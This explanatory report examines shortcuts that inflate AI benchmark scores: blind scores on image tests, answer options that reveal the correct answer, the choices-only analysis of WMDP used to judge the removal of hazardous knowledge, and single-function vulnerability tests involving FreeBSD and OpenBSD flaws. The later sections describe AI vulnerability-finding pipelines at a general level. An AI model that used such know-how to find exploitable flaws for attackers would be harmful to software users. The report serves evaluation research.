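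Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of knowledge in many subjects, Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 45.2% to 20.4% when the images were removed. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which uses CT and MRI scans, several models fell to the chance level of 25% without images, although they stayed well above chance on MMMU's medical questions. On the multiple-choice questions of *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, five models averaged an F1 score of 0.182 without images, compared with 0.180 for guessing. Asking questions in words therefore doesn't inevitably lead to high scores without images.

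However, a blind score near chance does not rule out statistical shortcuts. GPT-4o's blind score on CV-Bench was also near chance, even though books were almost always the closer object. The models tested on these three benchmarks might do better after training on similar questions, as the text-only X-ray model did.

In *Mirage Probes*, a reply to *Mirage*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model answering without an image sometimes works directly from the text and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They gave open models the same questions with and without images and sorted the responses into two groups by how much the image changed them. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a response's group from the model's internal activity. The best probes were 96% to 97% accurate on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little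 context, and 71% to 76% accurate on MedXpertQA-MM. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that this difference is a sign of two mechanisms.

The sorting method has a weakness, because the image may have confirmed an answer that stays the same. The distinction matters less for benchmark scores than for safety in use. An imagined X-ray contains only what the model took from the question or already knew, so whichever way the model answers, it can beat chance only if the text or its prior knowledge points to the correct answer.

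### Searching with an image and a written change

In composed image retrieval, a model receives a reference image and a written request to change something in it, such as a photograph of a dress and a request for shorter sleeves. The model then has to find a matching image in a large collection. The task is meant to test whether a model can combine the two inputs. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, ran eleven models on four benchmarks with both inputs, with only the text and with only the image. A search succeeded if a correct image was among the model's top ten results.

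| Benchmark | One input was enough | Both inputs were necessary | No model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| CIRCO | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% |
| LaSCo | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| FashionIQ | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% |

The lower figures for LaSCo and FashionIQ are partly due to searches that no model solved. Among the searches that at least one model solved, one input was enough for 85% on LaSCo and 57% on FashionIQ. Text was usually the more useful input. The text of one CIRR query, "three bottles of soft drink", describes the target so well that the reference image adds little. In other cases the written change is uninformative, but the target resembles the reference image.

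Luck explains almost none of this, unlike with yes/no questions. CIRR's collection has 21,552 images, so ten random picks would include the target about once in 2,000 searches. Across 22 such attempts, one for each model with each single input, the chance of at least one success would be about 1%.

The table overstates what any one model can do, because it counts a search as solvable with one input if any of the eleven models succeeds. On CIRR, the best single model solved 64.4% of the searches using either input alone, compared with 83.6% for all eleven models. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 70.1% of the searches with both inputs, 46.6% with only the text and 18.2% with only the image. Its score therefore depends heavily on the text, but using both inputs still adds 23.5 points over the text alone.

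Attimonelli and colleagues then had people review 4,741 of the searches that no model had solved with one input. The reviewers judged only 1,689 to be well formed, most often faulting the others because many images fitted the request. On the remaining CIRR searches, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate was 24.1%. The fall from 70.1% reflects both the removal of shortcuts and a harder set of searches, because the filter removed every search that any model could solve with one input. Of the 685 CIRR searches left before the review, 414 had not been solved by any model even with both inputs.

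## Answer options that reveal the correct answer

On many multiple-choice benchmarks, a model can beat random guessing using only the answer options. Researchers measure this with the choices-only score, the model's score when it sees the options but not the question. A high choices-only score usually results from how people or programs wrote the options.

### Sentence pairs and the habits of their writers

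Researchers first studied the problem closely in tests of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It was right on about 67% of SNLI, a large set of such pairs, and 53% of MultiNLI, its more varied successor. Guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports similar successes on several other datasets.

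The cause was how SNLI's hypotheses were collected. Paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Someone who writes many of these finds shortcuts. Given "A woman plays a violin in the street", a worker can write a true sentence by using more general words ("A person is playing an instrument"), a possible one by adding a motive ("She is earning money for her rent") and a false one by adding a negative ("Nobody is playing music"). Over thousands of captions, these shortcuts make "nobody" a sign of a false sentence and "instrument" a sign of a true one, whatever the caption says.

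Fact-checking benchmarks have a similar three-way format. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not give enough information. To create examples for the third answer, benchmark makers can insert a standard phrase saying that there is no evidence, use a passage about something else, or find a passage on the same subject that does not settle the claim.

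To test how much this choice matters, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, made several versions of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, that differed only in the evidence for the "not enough information" items. A classifier trained on the version with the standard phrase got a perfect F1 of 1.000 for that answer when the test items also used the phrase, and 0.000 when they used related but insufficient passages. The result was the same for three networks, each trained five times. A classifier trained on irrelevant passages learned to notice a change of subject, and recognised only 22% of 54 related but insufficient passages that people had checked.

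The 177 items in the SciFact test set consist of 61 items of this type, 76 supported claims and 40 refuted ones. A program that answered "not enough information" whenever it saw the standard phrase, and "supported" otherwise, would get 137 right, or 77%, without reading any evidence. A program that always answered "supported" would get 43%.

Qiu and colleagues chose the standard phrase as an easy case. A mixture of all the construction methods raised recognition of the 54 hard passages to 92%. The shortcut also came from training. Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, recognised 96% of those passages before training on the task, partly because it gave the "not enough information" answer too often. After training on the standard phrase, it recognised 1%. A high score on the "not enough information" answer is therefore hard to interpret unless the makers say how they produced the evidence.

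### Cues within a set of options

The best-known giveaway in multiple-choice questions is that the correct option tends to be longer than the others. Writers add qualifications to make it true without exceptions, and wrong options don't need them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest option gives the right answer on 46% of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, compared with 25% for random guessing. Knowing the answers to 28% of the questions and guessing on the rest would give the same score.

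More specific answer options are often longer. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, asked a language model what distinguished a group of WMDP's cybersecurity questions whose answers seemed easy to guess. According to its response, the correct answers were often "the most detailed/specific option" and avoided vague or generic wording. An option can be specific without being the longest, so shortening the correct answers would not necessarily remove this cue.

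If question writers include "all of the above" mainly when it is correct, its presence hints at the answer. It also helps test-takers answer correctly with only partial knowledge. In a four-option question, someone who recognises two of the other options as true can choose "all of the above" without considering the third, and someone who knows that one of them is false can rule out both that option and "all of the above", leaving two.

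Sometimes similarities between the options reveal the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes an earlier case study of TruthfulQA in which picking the odd one out of four options gave high accuracy without the question. This probably works because TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions, and versions of the same misconception tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the truth. The benchmark's makers responded with a second version that has only one wrong option, so no option can be the odd one out. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the new version's options, and it chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

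The strongest cues seem to arise when the correct and incorrect options have different authors. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday situation. People wrote the correct endings, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model can then pick the ending that reads as if a person wrote it. MMLU-Pro is a milder case. It expands MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, from four options per question to ten, using extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. This lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10% and should have made guessing harder.

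### Scores without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open language models the answer options from three benchmarks and 5 to 25 solved examples, but no questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%.

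To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers gave them the real questions with either blank options or the correct answer printed four times, so that only a model that remembered the answer letter could do well. The models rarely beat the baseline, and only slightly when they did. This makes exact memorisation an unlikely explanation, although the test would miss a model that had learned the answers with the options in a different order.

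To find out whether the cues lay in single options, Balepur and colleagues also had the models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model called two options true and one of them was correct, it earned half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have benefited from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested this way scored higher when judging options separately, which fits the idea that each machine-written ending has a recognisable style.

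Those models had only a few examples to learn from. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option on each benchmark without seeing the question, then tested it on items that were not in its training data. The last column of the table shows what share of items would need to have a complete shortcut to produce the model's score.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only score | Equivalent share of complete shortcuts |
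|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The MMMU-Pro result comes from a version with ten options per question. The model saw only the options, without the image or the question, and was still right about half the time. A blind score on this benchmark therefore reflects clues in the options as well as anything a model can infer from the question's wording.

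MMLU-Pro's choices-only score is two points higher than MMLU's, even though its six extra options lower chance accuracy by 15 points. The two benchmarks have somewhat different questions, so the distractors may not be the only reason. But YourBench, a program that uses a language model to write both questions and options, produced an imitation of MMLU with a choices-only score of 61%, compared with 39% for the original. SuperGPQA, whose makers also used a language model, shows a clear choices-only signal too.

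GoldenSwag shows how a benchmark repair can be incomplete. It contains the HellaSwag items that prompted models could not easily answer from the endings alone. Prompted models had a lower choices-only score on these items than on the full HellaSwag, but a trained classifier had a higher one. The remaining items still had cues that prompting did not bring out.

These figures measure how well a model can pick the correct answer from the options alone after training on each benchmark. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, a little over half its trained score. A general-purpose chat model may score closer to the lower figure. Even the trained scores are minimum estimates of how well correct options can be distinguished from wrong ones, because no single classifier finds every pattern. The scores also don't show whether a model relies on such cues when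 it is also given the question.

### Working out the question from its options

Models shown only the answer options sometimes choose correctly by reasoning rather than by using surface cues. If the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra, the question is probably about the capital of Australia, and a model that can recall the capital will choose Canberra. Unlike following a rule such as "pick the longest", this requires identifying what the four cities have in common, inferring a question that separates them and recalling the answer.

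Balepur and colleagues tested whether models can infer a missing question from its answer options by having them write the question and then answer it. Accuracy was close to the ordinary choices-only score, and on HellaSwag three of the four models did better this way. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the same benchmark lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

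They also read a sample of the questions that LLaMA-2 had written for ARC. In 50 cases where the model chose the correct answer, 43 of its questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. The model had therefore recovered the real question in about 18 of the 50 cases, so recovery cannot explain the other 32 or so. In a separate sample of invented questions that were answerable but different from the original, a person answering with the help of a search engine would have picked the right option only 29% of the time, barely better than guessing.

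Newer models can sometimes reconstruct a medical exam question from its answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the options from 2,576 questions in three medical benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether the result asked the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

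Nananukul and Kejriwal first treated reconstruction as a sign that a model had seen the question in training, but their own checks suggest that the models inferred the question instead. Two independent runs of another model examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be worked out from the options and standard textbook knowledge. Neither run found a distinctive detail of the original question in any reconstruction, though this check is limited because the reconstructing models had been told not to invent details about patients. In a further test, the models had to complete a question from its first half. Naming the benchmark made their completions no closer to the real text, which is also evidence against word-for-word memory.

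Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes medical knowledge, but it makes the score misleading because these examinations are supposed to test whether someone can apply that knowledge to a particular patient. A model can infer a textbook question from a set of four diagnoses, and the answer to that question may well be the correct option. The model would then choose the same diagnosis even if the patient's age, symptoms and test results were different, but it would still get a point meant for interpreting the case.

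The same study also tested the twelve models on the questions without the options. When the models had to write their own answers, their average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing explains only part of the drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 63%, 19 points below the 82.3% the models averaged with the options.

Those 19 points are not all due to framing artifacts. A doctor who cannot name a disease unaided may correctly recognise it in a list, or use real knowledge to rule out the alternatives. Some questions make little sense without their options. One dental question in the study, for example, asks which statement about a particular tooth is true, and without the options many answers would be correct. The 31-point drop is good evidence that these models recognise answers more reliably than they produce them, but much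 weaker evidence of how often the options give an answer away.

### WMDP-Bio without its questions

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public multiple-choice test released in March 2024. Subject experts wrote it to measure knowledge that is related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but harmless enough to publish. Researchers often use it to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the chance level, so any way of scoring higher without the knowledge can make it look as if the removal failed.

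O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without the questions themselves. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. If they had been guessing independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. If they had scored as they did but their successes were unrelated, the number would have been only about 179, so the models must be responding to some of the same features. Llama 3.3, at least, is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out.

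If the 405 questions count as complete shortcuts, the shortcut floor is

F = 0.318 + 0.682 × 0.25 = 0.489

or about 49%. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on this test. Its final score was 52.8%. After correcting for chance alone, that would suggest knowledge of 37% of the answers. Correcting for the shortcut floor gives 8%.

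The second estimate is too low because the formula assumes that a model uses every shortcut, but the unfiltered model answered only 73% of the 405 shortcut questions correctly. Its score on the other 868 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues kept as a separate test called WMDP-Bio Robust, is a better guide. The model scored 43.2% on them, or 24% after correcting for chance. If it knew the answers to the shortcut questions equally often, it must have used about half of the available shortcuts.

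The robust subset still contains some hints. The published figures imply that the three models would score 34%, 29% and 27% on it without seeing the questions. Their scores were bound to fall because their successes determined which questions were removed. A different model, or one trained on similar options as in Chandak and colleagues' experiment, might find cues that these three missed.

### Models that never read about the subject

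In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it restored documents that a classifier had labeled safe. The table shows the results on each set of questions.

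| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.3% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The first figure for the strong filter follows from the two subsets. O'Brien and colleagues print 39.9%, which does not match them.

Both filtered models scored lower than a program that always picks the longest option. They still scored 14 to 16 points above chance on the full test, which alone would suggest that a good deal of hazardous knowledge had survived. On the robust questions, they scored 9 to 10 points above chance. The strong filter also looks slightly more effective than the weak one on the full test, but only because of the shortcut questions. On the robust questions, the weak filter has the lower score by seven questions, a difference that could easily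 be chance.

The study's main finding holds on both the robust questions and the full test. After correction for chance, the unfiltered model's score on the robust questions corresponds to knowing 24% of the answers, and the filtered models' scores correspond to 12% or 13%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the apparent knowledge, a similar proportion to the 42% to 49% on the full test. Shortcuts inflated every score more than they changed the ratio between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores.

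In the table, the strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the 405 shortcut questions, compared with 9 on the robust ones. This is surprising because, if the shortcut questions depended only on features such as length, a model that had read less biology should do about as well on them as any other. A likely reason is that many options are complete factual statements, so a model that knows some biology can recognise the true one without seeing the question. This is close to the skill that a knowledge test is meant to measure, although the choices-only method counts it as a shortcut.

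The 405 are therefore probably a mixture of questions that anyone could guess from the style of the options and questions that someone who knows the subject could answer without seeing the question. The more there are of the second kind, the further the 49% floor is above what a model that knows no biology would score. It can't be far off, since always picking the longest option scores 46% with no knowledge. Removing all 405 also makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to artifacts, because questions that three models can answer from the options alone are likely to be easier than average.

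### Distorted conclusions about removed knowledge

Other approaches besides filtering include unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget knowledge. Researchers then attack the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. Shortcuts can mislead them at every stage.

Answer options that reveal the correct answer can change which method looks best. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering did better on a second version of the test. In that version, they scored each answer separately by the probability the model gave it, so the model could not compare options. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, including those with "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076,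 the filtered models scored at about the chance level. Their points above chance on the robust questions may therefore come partly from comparing options. However, recognising an answer in a list is also easier than giving it a high probability on its own, so the models may retain some weak knowledge.

An attack can appear to restore knowledge that a model still lacks. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the filtered models' internal activity until the models did well on a small set of practice questions. The models' scores then rose on other multiple-choice questions but not on the version without answer options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

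In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false statements about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to suppress knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents should not teach correct facts. They suggest that biology-themed text made the models better at using the hints in the answer options, though they did not test this separately.

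Sondej and Yang found a similar puzzle with the cybersecurity questions. After making a model forget a set of facts, they retrained it on other facts from the same field, and its accuracy on some of the forgotten ones recovered. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where this happened (52%) and in 1 of the 7 where it did not (14%). This pattern would be expected if the model had relearned how to guess. But both groups are small, and a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

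A score can also understate what a model knows if the model loses the ability to handle the format. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, applied an existing unlearning method to Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Its score on the biology questions dropped sharply, and it answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25% before. A model that keeps choosing the same letter will score near chance whatever it still knows, so the low score alone does not show whether the model has forgotten the answers or stopped choosing properly.

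O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one version of this problem for their filtered models, which might have been unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions because the filter removed examples of them along with the biology. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items about other subjects. Both gained only about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them remained.

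Farrell and colleagues wanted to use only facts that their model, Gemma-2b-it, really knew. Before unlearning, the model answered 44.0% of the biology questions correctly. They put the four options of each question in all 24 possible orders and kept the questions that the model got right every time, which left 172 questions, or 13.5%. This filter is a good safeguard against lucky guesses and a preference for a particular letter, but it doesn't remove cues in the options themselves, since the longest option is still the longest in every order.

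The distortion matters less for models that score very high. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) reports that leading models already scored 80% to 90% on the biology questions by early 2025. Those scores depended partly on the format, because they fell by 9% to 13% of their original value when Ivanov and Volkov added six implausible city names to each question as extra wrong options. Even so, the models must have known much of the material. Correcting for chance alone lowers scores of 80% and 90% to 73% and 87%, and correcting for the 49% floor lowers them to 61% and 80%. The same two corrections lower a score of 50% to 33% and 2% respectively. Studies of filtering and unlearning usually work with scores near or below 50%, so how they treat shortcuts can determine whether a model appears to know a third of the answers or almost none.

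## Security tests that hand the model the vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. To find one in a large program, a person or model has to search thousands of files for suspicious code, recognise the flaw, and rule out code that looks dangerous but is safe. Many tests show a model one function (a short, named block of code) and ask whether it is vulnerable, so the tester has already done the searching. If every function in the test is flawed, the model has no safe code to rule out either, and only has to recognise the flaw.

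### Datasets of single functions

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability detection with machine learning, all from leading journals and conferences. In 88% of them, a model receives a single function and classifies it as vulnerable or not.

It is often impossible to tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. One function in DiverseVul, a widely used dataset, divides by a number it receives from other code. The program crashes if that number is zero. The other code may check for zero first, but the test item does not include that code.

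To see how common this is, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Two security researchers studied each function and the patch that changed it. They found a real flaw in only 151 of the 300, and all 151 depended on something outside the function, usually the values it receives or the behaviour of another function it calls. They also tried to invent surrounding programs that would make 90 functions labelled secure vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

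This shows that a single function rarely contains enough information to tell for certain whether it is vulnerable, but it may still contain some evidence. For example, an unchecked division is suspicious even when the calling code is hidden, so a skilled reader might do better than chance.

The wrong labels are stronger evidence against the high scores. The datasets' makers counted a function as vulnerable if a security patch had changed it, but patches also tidy up code and adjust other functions to fit the repair. In the sample from BigVul, another of the three datasets, only 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable were flawed. A perfect detector would flag only those 39, so it would find 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable, with no false alarms by the dataset's own labels. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.39/1.39, or 0.56. The best published program scored 0.96. It can only have done so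 by flagging many of the mislabelled functions, so it must have learned something other than the presence of a flaw, such as what patched functions tend to look like.

Risse and colleagues then trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function. The table compares its F1 with that of the best published programs. It also shows the F1 of a program that calls every function vulnerable, which is 2p/(1 + p) if a share p of the functions is labeled vulnerable.

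| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | Calling everything vulnerable | Word counts | Best published program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking because word counts capture almost nothing about how the code works. The F1 scores on Devign mean little, since calling everything vulnerable scores higher than word counts and nearly as high as the best program. Accuracy is more informative there, at 63% for word counts, 68% for the best program, and 52% for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the best program must use something else, which could be real skill or a subtler shortcut.

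Risse and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that such programs can identify vulnerabilities in single functions. They call shortcuts the only plausible explanation for the high scores but acknowledge that they did not prove the leading programs use them. An earlier study by Risse and Böhme supports their suspicion, since leading programs did barely better than chance at telling a flawed function from its repaired version.

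### Eight models and one FreeBSD function

Those programs were mostly specialised classifiers trained on the datasets. In 2026, a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, raised the same problem for large language models. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and restricted access because of its hacking ability.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model a program with all its source code and asked it, in essence, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy could run the program to check suspected flaws, and a final copy reviewed the resulting reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under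 $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

A few days later, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a lot of this work. He used another of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The affected function copies data from a network message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. Fort gave eight small or cheap models this function and some background, and all eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The models also worked out roughly how much space was left in memory, so they were not just answering "vulnerable" to everything.

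The same models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which involves a subtle interaction between several steps. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation, and one other model recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Giving a model the vulnerable function therefore does not always make the flaw easy to recognize, and the eight-out-of-eight result may reflect how easy the FreeBSD flaw is to spot as much as how capable the models are.

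### The same flaw in a whole file

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, tested how much isolating the vulnerable code had helped. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the affected function, with eight runs per model in each condition. The table shows how often the models identified the right function and explained part of the flaw's mechanism in their main finding on FreeBSD.

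| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

DeepSeek R1's result is a range because Semgrep's two tables differ on one run. Gemini named the right function in all eight runs where the prompt contained only that function, but it had no other function to choose from.

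In the larger file, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the function in seven of the eight runs, but only after reporting something else first. Part of its difficulty was therefore in ranking possible flaws by importance, and a test with a single function removes that step too.

Semgrep says that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This is hard to reconcile with two models' perfect records on the isolated function, unless isolating the function counts as such a hint. No run received Semgrep's top mark, which required the model to give the limit on the size of the incoming data or the size of the resulting overflow. FreeBSD defines that limit outside the function, so the models may have missed the top mark because they lacked a fact rather than because they reasoned badly.

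When the models were given the whole OpenBSD file, no run identified all three parts of the flaw. When they were given only the function, Opus and Qwen each found all three parts once and DeepSeek found them twice, while most of their other runs found two. The scoring looked for key terms, so it counted one of DeepSeek's answers as a success because it contained all three parts, even though the answer concluded that the code was safe.

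### What AISLE's prompts gave away

The two companies describe AISLE's prompts differently. Fort says the models received "architectural context", such as the fact that the data came from the network, while Semgrep says they received a precise description of how the vulnerability works.

In a Hacker News thread started by johnfn, the commenter BoiledCabbage quotes the opening of the published FreeBSD prompt. The quoted passage explains when the function runs, identifies the two fields that come from the incoming message, and gives the size limit defined elsewhere. It does not mention a missing check or name a type of flaw, so Semgrep's description is too strong for this prompt, at least as quoted. But Fort's summary leaves out the size limit, and BoiledCabbage adds that the prompt included only 27 of the function's 60 lines.

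Semgrep's description is more accurate for OpenBSD. Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in the prompts. The OpenBSD flaw depends on wraparound, which happens when a number exceeds the largest value its storage can hold.

The FreeBSD background told the models where the inputs come from and gave them a value defined elsewhere, the kind of information that Risse and colleagues found missing from single functions. This made the question answerable, but it also pointed the models towards the answer, since the prompt put the source of the data next to its maximum size.

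Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search and gather similar context automatically. That is plausible for the background facts, which a program could look up, but less so for the cut from 60 lines to 27, because it is easier to leave out lines without losing the flaw when you know where the flaw is. An automatic system would also prepare the same kind of briefing for thousands of harmless functions, and AISLE's first experiment did not include any.

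### The repaired function

After Fort published these results, X user Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
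| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

If a test contains only flawed functions, a program that always answers "vulnerable" scores 100%, which is the test's shortcut floor. Adding the repaired version of each function, a matched negative that looks almost the same but has the opposite answer, lowers the floor to 50%. The six models were right in 24 of the 36 runs, or 67%.

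The models' usual argument for the false alarms was that the data length could be negative and so pass the new check. Fort points out that FreeBSD declares the length as a type that cannot be negative. A model that saw only the function could not see that declaration, which is in another file. But the missing declaration does not fully explain the mistake, because C's rules would make the check work even if the length could be negative.

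False alarms matter so much because most code is not vulnerable. Let π be the share of functions that are flawed, d the share of flawed functions that a model flags, and f the share of sound functions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one function in 1,000 is flawed, a model with the detection rate (d = 1) and false-positive rate (f = 12/18) from Fort's experiment would flag the flawed function and 666 of the 999 sound ones. Only one alarm in 667, or about 0.15%, would be real.

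Repaired code is an unusually hard negative, so this does not predict how the models would do in a real scan. *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026), the record of FreeBSD's repair, describes a single added check. The function still does everything else that made it suspicious, such as copying network data into a fixed-size buffer. Most functions do nothing like this, so the models would probably flag far fewer of them. If they flagged 5% of sound functions, about 2% of alarms would be real, and if they flagged 1%, about 9% would be. Half the alarms would be real only if the rate were about 0.1%. Fort's experiment cannot show which of these rates is closest, because all 18 runs on sound code used the same function.

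Another of Fort's tests suggests that the choice of negative matters a lot, because a model's ability to dismiss one false alarm is poor evidence that it can dismiss others. The test used a short Java snippet that appears to put a user's input into a database query but actually discards it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the code as not exploitable, while GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on the FreeBSD pair, labeled it a critical flaw. Many larger models from leading developers also got it wrong, though the newest Claude models at the time passed.

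### Scanning without a chosen function

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, a third security company, tested a level of framing between the whole file and the single function. The testers chose the file, but the model divided it into pieces. A separate copy of the model then examined each piece and could consult the rest of the code. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces.

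Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three out of three attempts. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, although it had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 never found it. Semgrep used the same files, so the models seem to have needed a procedure that made them examine every part of a file more than they needed a person to pick out the function. The comparison is incomplete because Vidoc does not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 pieces.

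AISLE went further and scanned an entire codebase. Fort's *System Over Model* presents a simple program that sends every file to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings over several rounds, using text searches of the rest of the code.

Fort first tried the extra review on the 1,653-line file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and raised no alarm about it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test on the isolated function. Their false alarms on the repaired code fell from 4 of 9 runs to 1 of 9, while their detections fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The extra review seems to have removed most of the false alarms but also to have made the models miss the flaw more often. The figure for the repaired file covers only alarms about this flaw, so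 the models may have raised others.

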